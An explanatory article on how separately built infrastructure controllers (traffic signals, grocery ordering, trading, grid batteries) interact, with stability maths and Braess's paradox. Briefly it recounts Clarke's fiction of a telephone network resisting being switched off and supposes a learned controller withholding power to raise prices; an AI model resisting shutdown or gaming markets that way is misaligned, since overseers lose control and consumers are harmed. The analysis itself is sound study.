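# Accidental collective intelligence among single-purpose AI systems in infrastructure

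## The idea, its origins and the terms needed

Accidental collective intelligence is the idea that many automated systems, each built by a different organisation for one job, could come to act together in ways nobody designed, and that the combination might be intelligent. These systems run infrastructure. They time traffic lights, order food for shops, trade securities and balance power grids. Most have no general abilities.

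In an imagined city, four such systems could cause problems together even if each did its job and no one attacked them. The transport department uses one to control traffic lights, a supermarket chain uses another to order food and manage its cold stores, an investment firm uses a third to trade energy contracts, and the grid operator uses the fourth to match power supply to demand. On a hot afternoon power runs short, so the grid software calls on expensive generators and the price of electricity jumps. The trading program buys as the price rises, which pushes it higher still. When the price reaches a preset level, the supermarket's cold stores cut their cooling to save money. Some chilled food spoils, and the ordering software brings the evening deliveries forward to replace it. Electric delivery vans crowd one junction, where the lights stay green for longer to let them through. The vans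 return to the depot early and plug in to recharge, so demand for power climbs again just when the grid operator expected it to fall.

Eight terms are enough to describe that afternoon and most of what researchers have studied since.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose system | Software built to do one job in one sector | A program bids in an electricity market and does nothing else. |
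| General-purpose agent | An AI system, usually built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text), that can take on many kinds of task | An assistant books freight in the morning and writes code in the afternoon. |
| Controller | Any automated system that reads a measurement and acts on it, whether engineers wrote its rule by hand or a training process produced it | A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 19 degrees. |
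| Coupling | A link through which one system's action changes what another system measures or can do | Early deliveries lengthen the queue that a traffic-light sensor measures. |
| Shared signal | A price or measurement that many controllers read at the same time | Thousands of home batteries read the same hourly electricity price. |
| Feedback loop | A chain of effects in which a system's action returns to change its own input | A trading program's purchases raise the price that it reads next. |
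| Emergent behaviour | Behaviour of the whole that comes from interaction and that no part shows when studied alone | A traffic jam rolls backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. |
| Cascade | A failure that spreads because each loss overloads or disables the next part | One power line trips, its load shifts to a second line, and the second line trips too. |

### Two claims

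The idea contains two claims that people often conflate. The unpredictability claim is that the combined effects of single-purpose systems can be hard to foresee even when each works as designed. The collective-intelligence claim, which is much stronger, is that the combination could itself solve problems or pursue ends across many domains.

Unpredictability and intelligence do not imply each other. Weather is hard to predict a month ahead, and nobody takes that as a sign that the atmosphere is intelligent. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner. So a surprising blackout, however large, is not by itself evidence of intelligence.

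The claims therefore need different evidence. To support the unpredictability claim, an investigator has to show that each part behaved as its makers intended, that the harm came through the links between parts, and that people who knew the parts well did not see it coming. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. To support the collective-intelligence claim, an investigator would have to show that the network can solve problems that none of its parts can, over a wide range of subjects, without people quietly supplying the solutions. Evidence that the network pursued a goal would have to include some sign of persistence, such as finding a second route to the same result after someone blocked the first.

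"Hard to foresee" also covers two different situations. Sometimes tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so no forecast stays accurate for long. Perhaps more often, the information needed for a forecast is split among different owners. Someone with all four designs from the city above could simulate the hot afternoon and find the loop in a day, but each design belongs to a different organisation, and none has a reason to ask for the others'. Better information sharing could have made this second kind of outcome foreseeable.

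### Where the idea comes from

The purest version of the idea comes from fiction, where ordinary switching equipment becomes a mind. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), telephones around the world ring at 1.50 one morning in December 1975, about two hours after new satellites have joined the separate telephone networks into one. Over lunch, a mathematician, John Williams, tells his fellow engineers that brains and telephone exchanges are both systems of switches. He says that the brain has some fifteen billion neurons, that the world's exchanges had more switches than that by 1960, and that they now have about five times as many. He compares joining the networks to pushing together two lumps of uranium that were harmless apart, and says that the system has passed a critical point and become, for want of a better word, conscious. Meanwhile, the café lights flicker,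 traffic stands still, railway signals fail, and a colleague arrives with a bank statement showing a credit of just under a billion pounds.

Nearly everything the engineers notice is a malfunction. Williams even attributes the bank statement to a computer adding a string of nines to an overdraft of £102. A reader could accept all of this as joint failure, which is the unpredictability claim, without believing that the network has a mind. The exception comes when an engineer points out that they can always switch the satellites off, and soon afterwards the radio reports that the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground. This is the only event in which Clarke gives the network something that looks like a goal it acts to protect.

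Clarke was not the first to use this idea. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Internet* sets his story beside Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) and traces both to "a vague sense that sufficient connectivity could spontaneously generate inimical AIs". "Vague" is a fair description, because the number of switches in a network does not determine what the network computes. An exchange that connects calls still connects calls when it is joined to a million others. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from Damien Broderick's book on rapid technological change, flatly rejects Clarke's premise that the telephone network could "wake up" at some critical density. Broderick thought AI programs on very fast machines might do so, which shifts the question from how many parts a network has to what they do.

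Nearly all later writers put something more capable than a switch into the network. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought the idea into technological forecasting at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) listed four ways technology might produce intelligence greater than human. One was that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up". The users matter because Vinge later treats networks as a form of intelligence amplification, meaning technology that extends human minds, and describes an internet with "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)" in it. Such a network has general intelligence in its parts from the start.

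A second remark in the same paper is more directly about infrastructure. Vinge writes that if networking has spread into "ubiquitous embedded systems", the small computers inside ordinary equipment, then on the day superhuman intelligence arrives "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". But he seems to be describing how the event would look from outside. In the preceding sentence, researchers set off the change by accident while adjusting a model's parameters, so the new intelligence would spread through the embedded systems but would not originate in them.

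The phrase "global brain" belongs to a looser tradition that treats the planet's connected computers as one thinking system. Markoff (2009), in *The Coming Superbrain*, reported that Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, was writing a book forecasting that these computers might someday act in a coordinated way and perhaps exhibit intelligence, though he was unsure how soon. The "perhaps" is justified because machines can coordinate without producing intelligence, as clocks on a network do.

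Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how general ability could come from narrow parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that earlier studies had typically pictured advanced AI as the mind of a rational agent with goals, and proposed to look at AI systems as services that perform tasks. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in January 2019, argues that research and development is itself a collection of tasks, which AI can automate like any others. The result is a process that can develop new services as people need them. In Drexler's words, "Automated service development is general intelligence", even though each individual service can stay narrow.

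In Drexler's account, people build a development process in order to produce new abilities. That mechanism is hardly accidental, though the account is sometimes cited as a forerunner of accidental intelligence in networks. The four systems in the imagined city have no such process, so they will not produce software to schedule ambulances if the city later needs it.

The version closest to infrastructure comes from Mohammed Gharbawi, who works in the Bank of England's Fintech Hub. He set it out in *The gathering swarm*, an August 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog, which carries staff members' own views and not the Bank's. Gharbawi argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people over a wide range of tasks, might arise from the bottom up through interactions among agents that each specialise in narrow tasks. One of the post's analogies fits infrastructure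 well. Ants coordinate without a leader by leaving pheromone trails, so each ant responds to what others have done to their shared surroundings (biologists call this stigmergy). Automated systems in different companies can similarly affect one another through a price or a queue, without exchanging messages.

Gharbawi's present-day examples include logistics networks, trading algorithms and coordinated traffic signals. They don't fully support the argument, because the software in each works within one sector, and none shows traffic signals and trading programs forming anything together. Gharbawi also concedes that such systems "clearly do not have the agency and intentionality necessary for general intelligence", and offers them only as a conceptual foundation. Gharbawi's warning that harmful behaviour can emerge from agents that are each benign, as it does in financial markets, is better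 supported. This unpredictability claim does not depend on the post's claims about AGI. In the same year, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, named the stronger possibility patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence that appears first in a network of less general agents. However, they had in mind agents that can hand tasks to one another.

### Why failures of plain automation count

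Many of the controllers that run infrastructure involve no machine learning. They follow rules that an engineer wrote by hand, such as disconnecting a particular load if the frequency drops below a set value. These controllers can still serve as evidence about AI, because their joint effect often depends on what the rule does and how many others follow a similar rule, and hardly at all on where the rule came from.

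A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose a grid is short of power by an amount *e*, and *n* battery controllers all read the shortage at the same moment. Each supplies a fraction *k* of the missing power, knowing nothing of the others, and absorbs the same fraction when there is a surplus. After one round the remaining shortage is

(1 − *nk*) × *e*.

If *k* is 0.3, a single controller shrinks the shortage by 30% each round until it fades away, so any owner who tests one battery will be satisfied with it. Six controllers overshoot, turning a shortage of 100 megawatts into a surplus of 80 and then a shortage of 64, but the swings die out. With a seventh, the multiplier becomes −1.1 and each swing is larger than the last. With ten, the 100-megawatt shortage becomes a surplus of 200 megawatts and then a shortage of 400. Real grids have delays, limits and other equipment that this arithmetic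 leaves out. Still, in this example, adding a seventh controller makes the swings grow even though the first six are unchanged, and the formula is the same whether an engineer set *k* to 0.3 or a neural network learned that value in training.

Learning could make the result better or worse. A controller that trains on the outcomes of its own actions might learn to make gentler corrections, with a smaller *k*, which would reduce the swings. It might equally learn to earn more by holding back power until the others have driven the price up, a strategy that no one wrote. If training continues after installation, earlier safety tests may no longer describe the system. And if several firms buy the same trained model, their controllers may all react alike where hand-written rules from different engineers would have varied. A failure among hand-written controllers is therefore good evidence that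 an arrangement of links is dangerous, but weaker evidence of what learning systems would do in that arrangement.

The difference matters more for the collective-intelligence claim. Fixed rules can combine to produce a complicated computation, but a network cannot get better at an unfamiliar kind of problem unless at least one of its rules or links changes with experience. In much of today's infrastructure, rules and links change only when an engineer changes them.

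Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of these questions. A mathematical model can prove that sound parts fail together under stated conditions, although real grids or markets may never meet those conditions. Simulations can include far more detail, such as actual road layouts or thousands of traders, but their results depend on assumptions about how the controllers behave. Measurements of working systems can show how large an effect is and how often it occurs, but so much changes at once in a live market that the cause is hard to isolate. The investigation of a failure can trace the chain of events and establish that it happened. However, investigators mostly study disasters, so their reports cannot show how often the same links did no harm. Scenario studies and official warnings record what informed people consider plausible, which is useful for planning but does not show how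 often it happens. Only experiments on groups of AI systems test collective problem-solving directly. Most of them use general-purpose agents that can converse and divide up work, so a success there does not show that a traffic light and a stock-ordering program that share only a road could do the same.

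## How separately built systems come to affect one another

Software already does all four jobs in the imagined city, but the use of machine learning varies widely between sectors. It is routine in securities trading and route guidance, and still rare in the equipment that switches traffic lights.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Hundreds of local agencies run the more than 320,000 traffic lights in the United States, and most of the lights repeat fixed timings, according to *A Machine Learning Method for Predicting Traffic Signal Timing* (2023). An engineer writes one plan for the morning peak and others for the rest of the day, and the controller switches between them at set times. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) describes this as still the most common method, mainly because of its low cost and reliability. A fixed-time light can affect other systems by delaying their vehicles, but it does not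 react to those systems because it does not measure traffic.

Adaptive signals measure traffic and adjust their timing to suit it. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Aleksandar Stevanovic, a civil engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates that only 4 to 5% of US signals are adaptive. They are more common in London, whose 6,400 automated junctions and crossings form one of Europe's largest networks. Much of that network runs on SCOOT, a system more than 30 years old. SCOOT uses sensors to detect traffic and adjusts the timings to manage queues and favour buses, according to Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. Its replacement, FUSION, uses more data and computing power, but Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026) mentions AI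 sensors only as a possible later upgrade. Separately, more than 1,000 London cameras use AI to tell bicycles from lorries, which helps planners decide, for example, how long pedestrians get to cross.

For years, researchers have trained traffic-signal controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. The traffic-signal work that Gharbawi cited is part of this research. Few of these controllers have been used on real streets, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the controllers' limited ability to handle varying traffic.

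Where learned models influence traffic signals, a person usually decides whether to apply their recommendations. Google's Project Green Light uses machine learning and driving data from Google Maps to recommend new signal timings to about 20 cities. Vancouver joined in July 2026. Google's software is not connected to the city's signals, and city engineers decide whether to adopt each suggestion, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Boston has changed 114 intersections on Google's advice. In the second phase of its pilot, average delay at the newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5%, according to City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

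Route guidance relies on learning much more directly. Google DeepMind (2020) described how Google Maps predicts travel times with a graph neural network, a model suited to data where connections matter, such as a road map. The predictions help determine the routes drivers see, and no engineer reviews each one.

Grocery ordering has the thinnest public record of the four. Most of what is public comes from retailers and their suppliers, who have little reason to publish their ordering rules or their mistakes. Shops have long calculated an order as the sales expected before the next chance to restock, plus a reserve, minus the stock on hand and the stock already on its way. A shop that expects to sell 120 cartons of milk, wants 20 in reserve, has 50 on the shelf and is waiting for 40 will order another 50. Retailers usually use machine learning only for the sales forecast. The British chain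 Morrisons adopted machine-learning software for forecasting and ordering from Blue Yonder in 2017, and the American chain Albertsons later brought in software from Afresh to recommend orders of fresh produce.

Finance is better documented. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, reports that machine learning is now widespread in algorithmic trading. Brokers use it to split a pension fund's large order into small pieces and to choose where and when to send each piece. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy or sell at any moment, use it to forecast prices over very short periods. The models combine signals from many assets, so a program that trades one share may react to a price move in a very different asset.

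In electricity, Tesla's Autobidder software decides when large batteries, including the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, should charge and when they should sell. Tesla describes it as a mix of machine learning and mathematical optimisation. Home batteries can do something similar with a rule as simple as selling above one price and buying below another. *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (van Cappellen and Groenewegen, 2025), a study for the Dutch grid operators' association, describes companies that steer customers' batteries for passive balancing. In passive balancing, power users and producers respond on their own account to published figures on the grid's imbalance by changing how much they use or produce. TenneT, the national grid operator, publishes the size and price of the imbalance a little over five minutes late, and the companies' software charges or discharges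 the batteries to profit from it.

### Five kinds of coupling

Engineers had classified the links between infrastructures before most of this software existed. In *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) distinguished four kinds of dependence. Physical dependence means that one system needs another's material output, as a coal power station needs the railway that delivers its coal. Cyber dependence means that a system needs information sent over a network. Geographic dependence comes from being in the same place, so that one accident can cut both a power line and a telephone cable under the same bridge. Logical dependence covers everything else, including links through prices and human decisions, such as when cheap petrol increases holiday traffic on motorways.

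This scheme is good for working out what stops if something breaks. But automated controllers also affect one another when nothing has broken. Some of the fastest effects fall into the logical category, which groups a price that batteries follow within minutes with laws and holiday habits. For controllers, it is more useful to sort the links by how one system's action reaches the next. Five routes cover most cases: a shared physical resource, a shared signal, a common supplier or model, direct messages and a shared human operator.

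Roads are the best-measured example of a shared physical resource. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten US cities. In each city, Google picked roughly 100 road segments that were often congested. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from them towards alternatives that took about as long, and on the days between it gave its normal advice. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by a median of around 2% on the targeted segments, and by about 0.35% over all affected segments, including those that took the extra traffic. Drivers who did not use the app benefited too. An adaptive signal on one of these roads would have measured a different queue, and perhaps changed its timing, without receiving any message from Google.

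The Google engineers chose their interventions to help. Ordinary route guidance, however, can move traffic from main roads into residential streets, causing noise and wear that nobody planned. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) attributes this to the combined effect of many people using such apps, each of whom gets a sensible route.

A shared signal can link controllers that have no physical resource in common, and it can overload a resource that only some of them share. Van Cappellen and Groenewegen modelled six Dutch neighbourhoods of 100 to 230 homes in which 10% of homes had a 5-kilowatt battery that followed the national imbalance signals of 2023. They added the electric cars and heat pumps they thought realistic for some neighbourhoods by 2030. The 10 to 23 batteries in each neighbourhood, acting together, raised the highest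 demand by 11 to 18% and the highest flow of power back to the grid by 12 to 38%. These extra peaks were rare, occurring in at most 20 quarter-hours a year for demand and 155 for the reverse flow.

This happens because the price reflects a shortage or surplus in the whole country, while the limit that matters is the capacity of a cable or fuse in one street. Responding to the price usually suits the local network too. When it doesn't, the local operator gets no warning, since the price signal appears only minutes beforehand. The study estimates that operators have measurements for roughly 40 to 50% of the low-voltage network, and they know little about where the batteries are. The companies that control the batteries do know, but privacy law may limit what they can share. The same batteries can also turn a national shortage into a surplus within a quarter of an hour.

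News can act as a shared signal too. In April 2025 an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then lost that gain after the White House denied the story. AFM presents this as a feedback loop among trading models that read the same feeds. The episode is evidence of how fast a shared signal can move a market, but weaker evidence of how much machines contributed, because human traders also read the post.

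A common supplier or model makes systems alike even if they never interact. Suppose 100 programs each forecast electricity demand for a different area, and each is typically wrong by 1 megawatt. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by √100 × 1 = 10 megawatts. If all 100 run the same model and make the same mistake, the total is wrong by 100 megawatts. Testing a single program would not reveal the difference. A failure at a shared supplier can also disrupt many unrelated businesses at once, as the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 did.

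Google supplies technology and data used across much of road traffic. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes one research programme that covers routing, signal timing and simulations in which city planners can test changes. Google Cloud also sells road agencies travel times from Google Maps, so an agency's staff and the drivers they manage may be using the same estimates. One conjecture is that these systems could form a loop. If a retimed junction speeds up, the app could send more drivers through it, and the new traffic could then change the next timing recommendation. Each step is plausible, but engineers' reviews would slow the loop considerably.

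Direct machine-to-machine messages are the easiest links to find, because someone had to build them. Each sector has had its own standards for decades. Banks and exchanges trade through the FIX protocol, retailers send suppliers orders as structured electronic documents, and power companies can use OpenADR to ask buildings to cut their consumption. These messages have a fixed vocabulary, so an electronic grocery order has fields for a quantity and a delivery date but no field for a question about power prices.

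Messages between systems may matter less than expected when the systems already share a road. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal controller whose copies at neighbouring junctions send one another written messages. In simulation, switching the messages off made little difference in ordinary traffic, probably because each junction's controller could already detect the vehicles its neighbours had released. The messages were critical, however, when several junctions had to clear a path for an ambulance.

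People connect systems as well. In Boston, a single traffic management centre applies Google's recommendations and makes its own retimings, 81 of them in one fiscal year. It also typically makes more than 1,000 live adjustments a month. An operator there could notice a conflict between two changes that neither program can detect. But human attention is also a shared resource, and it can run out. For example, when a blackout darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars sent the company's remote staff a surge of requests for guidance.

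### An illustrative chain from a hot evening to a late delivery

A hypothetical depot has 40 electric vans and a cold store. Separate programs control the charging and the cooling, both according to the price of power. On a hot evening, the price jumps at 18.00 because air conditioners keep running as solar output fades.

| Link | Measurement | Controller | Speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
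| Heat to power price | Expected demand and supply, then the actual shortage | Day-ahead auction, then the balancing market | A day ahead, then minutes | Documented |
| Price to vehicle charging | Published price | Charging software | Minutes | Documented for home batteries; possible for cars; conjecture for delivery depots |
| Price to cooling | Price and store temperature | Refrigeration controller | Minutes to switch off, hours for food to warm | Technically simple; conjecture as part of this chain |
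| Charging and cooling to departure time | Battery level and temperature at the loading doors | Scheduling software or a dispatcher | Tens of minutes to hours | Conjecture |
| Departure time to route | Predicted travel times | Routing software | Seconds to minutes | Documented for traffic in general; conjecture for these vans |
| Route to traffic signals | Vehicles passing sensors | Adaptive signals | Seconds to minutes; fixed-time signals don't react | Documented where signals adapt |

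The vans return at 17.00 and are due out again at 20.00. Each needs 30 kilowatt-hours from an 11-kilowatt charger, which takes 2 hours and 44 minutes, so they would normally be ready at 19.44. The charging software pauses from 18.00 to 19.30 to avoid the high price, so the vans aren't ready until 21.14 and the evening deliveries leave 74 minutes late.

This link is easy to break because it depends on both a tight schedule and charging software that has no access to that schedule. If the software had the departure time, it would pause charging for no more than 16 minutes and the vans would leave on schedule. Vans that did not have to go out until the next morning could wait several hours for cheaper power without affecting deliveries.

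A cold store can switch off its cooling for a while before its goods get too warm. Suppose the frozen store is at −22°C, has a limit of −18°C and warms by half a degree an hour with the cooling off. It can go eight hours without cooling. A chilled room at 3°C, with a limit of 5°C and warming by one degree an hour, can go only two. Opening the loading doors lets in hot air and shortens that time, so a manager might hold back chilled goods until the cooling resumes. This is physically reasonable, but there seems to be no public study that follows a change in power price through a cold store to a delivery round.

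On the road, the effect depends on how closely the vans bunch together. The busiest intersection in the Chinese network that Zou and colleagues studied handles up to 21,000 vehicles a day, an average of about 219 per quarter-hour. Forty vans are 0.2% of that daily traffic. If they all passed within one quarter-hour, though, they would add 18% to the average traffic for those 15 minutes, and an adaptive signal might well detect the brief increase.

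The chain becomes more serious if many depots respond to the same price. When the price drops at 19.30, the depot's 40 vans resume charging together and draw 440 kilowatts. If 500 such depots did this at once, they would add 220 megawatts of demand. The normal Dutch imbalance is between 200 and 400 megawatts, according to van Cappellen and Groenewegen, so a jump of that size could again move the price that started the chain, although the delays on the road would stay local. No one has documented delivery depots doing this on such a scale, but the Dutch study found that car batteries can respond to national price signals, and TenneT has tested the idea in a pilot.

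### General-purpose agents and common protocols

Single-purpose links still dominate in all four sectors, though the word "agent" can make this easy to miss. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the word for software that does anything from controlling a heating system to driving a car. By that definition, infrastructure has had many agents for decades, but general-purpose agents are much rarer.

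Traffic-R1, the controller that uses written messages, is the clearest road example. Its makers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general language model, on decisions by human traffic experts and then in simulated traffic. Traffic-R1 helps run ten intersections in a large Chinese city. For routine traffic, it drafts the next day's plan, which officials review and revise before use. A separate process handles incidents as they happen. In a six-week trial that alternated weekly between the new process and the old one, the average queue during busy hours fell by about 9%, from 34.5 to 31.3. Staff designed the plans and handled incidents under the old process, so the trial does not show that a language model outperforms a good adaptive system.

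Zou and colleagues call Traffic-R1 "general-purpose" because it can work at a new intersection without retraining, though it still has only one job. They write that signal systems now in use rely on hand-written rules and a good deal of human oversight. Traffic-R1 keeps much of its original language ability, so it might be easier to extend to other tasks than an older controller, but its deployment has not tested this.

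AFM found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, and that people typically still design the approvals around a model. Brokers and trading venues also control access to the market, so an agent cannot just connect and start trading. AFM treats markets in which agents mostly trade with each other as a scenario to prepare for.

Common protocols could change how controllers are linked faster than the controllers change. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard way for language-model applications to reach outside tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers describe their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Software developers use both widely, but examples of their use in the live control of power grids or traffic lights are hard to find.

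A common protocol is attractive because it needs only one adapter per system, while connecting every pair among *n* systems with custom links takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Four systems need six custom links or four adapters, so a protocol is hardly worth adopting. A hundred systems need 4,950 links or 100 adapters. With a common protocol, companies that would never have paid for a custom link between a charging program and a delivery schedule might get a connection almost free.

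This would help the imaginary depot, because an agent that could read the schedule could avoid pausing the charging for 90 minutes. The connection would also let an error in the schedule affect the chargers, which it previously could not.

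## Mathematical models of sound parts failing together

Whether a new connection helps or harms often depends on a few quantities, such as the age of a measurement and the number of controllers acting on it. A mathematical model includes those quantities and leaves out nearly everything else. Every part in such a model can follow its rule perfectly, so if the system still fails, the cause must be in the connections between parts.

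### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a grid operator publishes the imbalance between supply and demand, and several battery controllers respond to the published figure. Measuring and publishing take time, so every correction answers an imbalance that is already out of date. If *x*(*t*) is the imbalance at step *t*, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*),

where *d* is the delay in steps and *k* is the summed response of all the controllers. Six controllers that each correct 10% of the published imbalance give a *k* of 0.6.

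Suppose a power station fails at step 0, leaving the grid 100 megawatts short, and the delay is two steps. The controllers at first read figures from before the failure, so the shortage stays at 100 megawatts until the first correction takes effect at step 3. In the table, a minus sign means a surplus.

| Step | One controller | Six controllers | Seven controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
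| 3 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | −20 | −40 |
| 5 | 70 | −80 | −110 |
| 6 | 61 | −104 | −131 |
| 11 | 30 | 100 | 156 |
| 16 | 15 | −95 | −182 |
| 21 | 7 | 91 | 210 |

With one controller, the shortage shrinks smoothly. Six controllers together remove 60 megawatts at each of steps 3, 4 and 5, because their readings still show the original 100-megawatt shortage. By step 6 the grid has a surplus larger than that shortage. The later peaks are 100, 95 and 91 megawatts, so the swings fade slowly. With seven controllers, each peak is about a sixth larger than the one before.

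The imbalance settles only if

0 < *k* < 2 · sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1))).

Two theoretical ecologists, Simon Levin and Robert May, established this limit in 1976. *Stability of a delay difference system* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) restates it before moving to more general equations. For a delay of two steps, the limit is about 0.618, which six controllers stay under and seven exceed.

The formula comes from looking for a swing that neither grows nor fades. A correction lands *d* + ½ steps after the imbalance it answers, measured to the middle of the step in which it acts. For the swing to stay the same size, that lag has to be exactly a quarter of a cycle. With *d* = 2, a quarter-cycle lasts 2.5 steps and a full cycle lasts ten, which is why the peaks in the table are about five steps apart and alternate between surplus and shortage. The correction also has to be exactly as large as the swing's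 change from one step to the next. If the swing moves through an angle ω of its cycle each step, this requires *k* = 2 · sin(ω/2), and the quarter-cycle lag makes ω equal to π/(2*d* + 1). *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives a full proof. The proof tracks every possible pattern of movement as the response increases from zero, and shows that once a pattern starts to grow, it never fades again at a higher *k*.

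Longer delays leave room for far fewer controllers.

| Delay in steps | Limit on *k* | Most controllers that can each correct 10% and still settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 1 |

The result depends on each controller responding to the published figure without allowing for corrections already on their way, whether its own or the others', so the total response grows with each new owner. If seven owners agreed to divide a single 10% correction, the grid would behave as it does with one controller. The delay is also necessary. With current figures, seven controllers would cut a 100-megawatt shortage to 30 megawatts, then 9, then less than 3. The swings would fade even if only one of the seven had current figures and the other six stayed two steps behind.

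The equation also puts no limit on the batteries' power output. Real batteries have a maximum, so the swings would stop growing at some size, which the equation can't predict.

Corrections can pile up because of how parts are connected, as well as because of delay. *Stability Analysis of a Model for the Market Dynamics of a Smart Grid* (Sorrentino, Tolić and colleagues, 2013) models buildings that store energy and trade it with connected neighbours. Each building has a target for its store and lowers its price as the store rises above the target, and energy flows towards the higher price. The stores settle only if the price response stays below 2/*M*, where *M* depends on the pattern of connections. For 1,000 traders, with roughly one pair in ten linked at random, the limit is 0.0156. With the same number of links concentrated on a few hubs, it falls to 0.0026, a sixth of that. A hub that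 trades with hundreds of neighbours gets hundreds of corrections in a single step, so each one has to be smaller.

The rules of the market mattered even more. In a second version, no utility guaranteed supply, and each trader kept raising its price while its store was below target. No setting made that market stable, because the price was still high from earlier increases when a store reached its target, and buying continued. In a third version, a central market set one price for everybody at each step, and the stores returned to their targets. Because identical batteries can be stable or unstable depending on the trading rules, it is hard to certify a battery controller on its own.

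Drivers who follow a navigation app can behave much like the delayed battery controllers. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models two identical roads that share a steady stream of cars at about 85% of their capacity. Drivers tend to pick the road with the shorter reported travel time, but the reports are out of date. If one road starts with slightly more cars, traffic swings between the two. These swings die out if the reporting delay is short, but grow if it exceeds a critical value.

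On these roads, crowding makes the outcome worse because cars slow down so much that fewer leave each minute. Once a road passes a certain density, cars enter faster than they leave, and it jams. Almost every new driver then takes the other road, which also jams, even though the two roads together had room for all the traffic. The researchers got similar behaviour when they simulated individual cars on a small grid of streets.

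Krall and colleagues found two remedies. One is to average the reported travel times over a longer period, so that a brief peak has less influence. But an average includes old data, which adds delay. Averaging made the roads jam at lower traffic levels when the reports were almost current, but it nearly always helped when they were delayed by ten times the normal driving time. The other remedy is for fewer drivers to follow the reports, which has the same effect as removing a few battery controllers. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) explores a related idea for fleets of automated cars and reports advantages from choosing routes partly at random. Most of its experiments use a simple formula for congestion, though it also includes a first, more realistic test of 150 vehicles on two equivalent routes.

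### Braess's paradox

Up-to-date information would stop the swings, but it can leave everyone stuck in a bad arrangement. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip longer even if no driver makes a mistake.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city, either through town A or through town B. The road from the suburb to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The road from A to the city is wide and takes 45 minutes in any traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

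Then the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others copy this, and the narrow roads fill up. When all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who went back to an old route would spend 40 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, 85 in total, so nobody goes back.

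The link can shorten the average trip if few enough drivers use it. If exactly 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. But those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5, so the others would have a reason to switch. The link's effect also depends on the total number of drivers. With 1,000 drivers, it cuts the trip from 50 minutes to 20. Above 3,000, it starts to lengthen the trip, and at 9,000 it has no effect because nobody uses it.

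Navigation apps make the paradox more relevant because an app can show its users an existing road that other drivers don't know about.

| Drivers with the app | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – |

At every stage, a driver without the app would save at least five minutes by installing it. But once more than 2,500 people have it, even the app's users are slower than everybody was at the start. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, studied when extra information can slow down the people who receive it. They proved that only one class of road layout rules this out. Such a layout is a chain of sections, and within each section every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. On any other layout, some combination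 of travel times will produce the paradox. The researchers think few real road networks belong to the safe class, but the theorem does not show how often real roads have a harmful combination of travel times.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, drivers who choose routes independently spend at most a third more time in total than they would under the best possible arrangement. In the example, they spend about 24% more. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that giving drivers different information doesn't raise the one-third limit.

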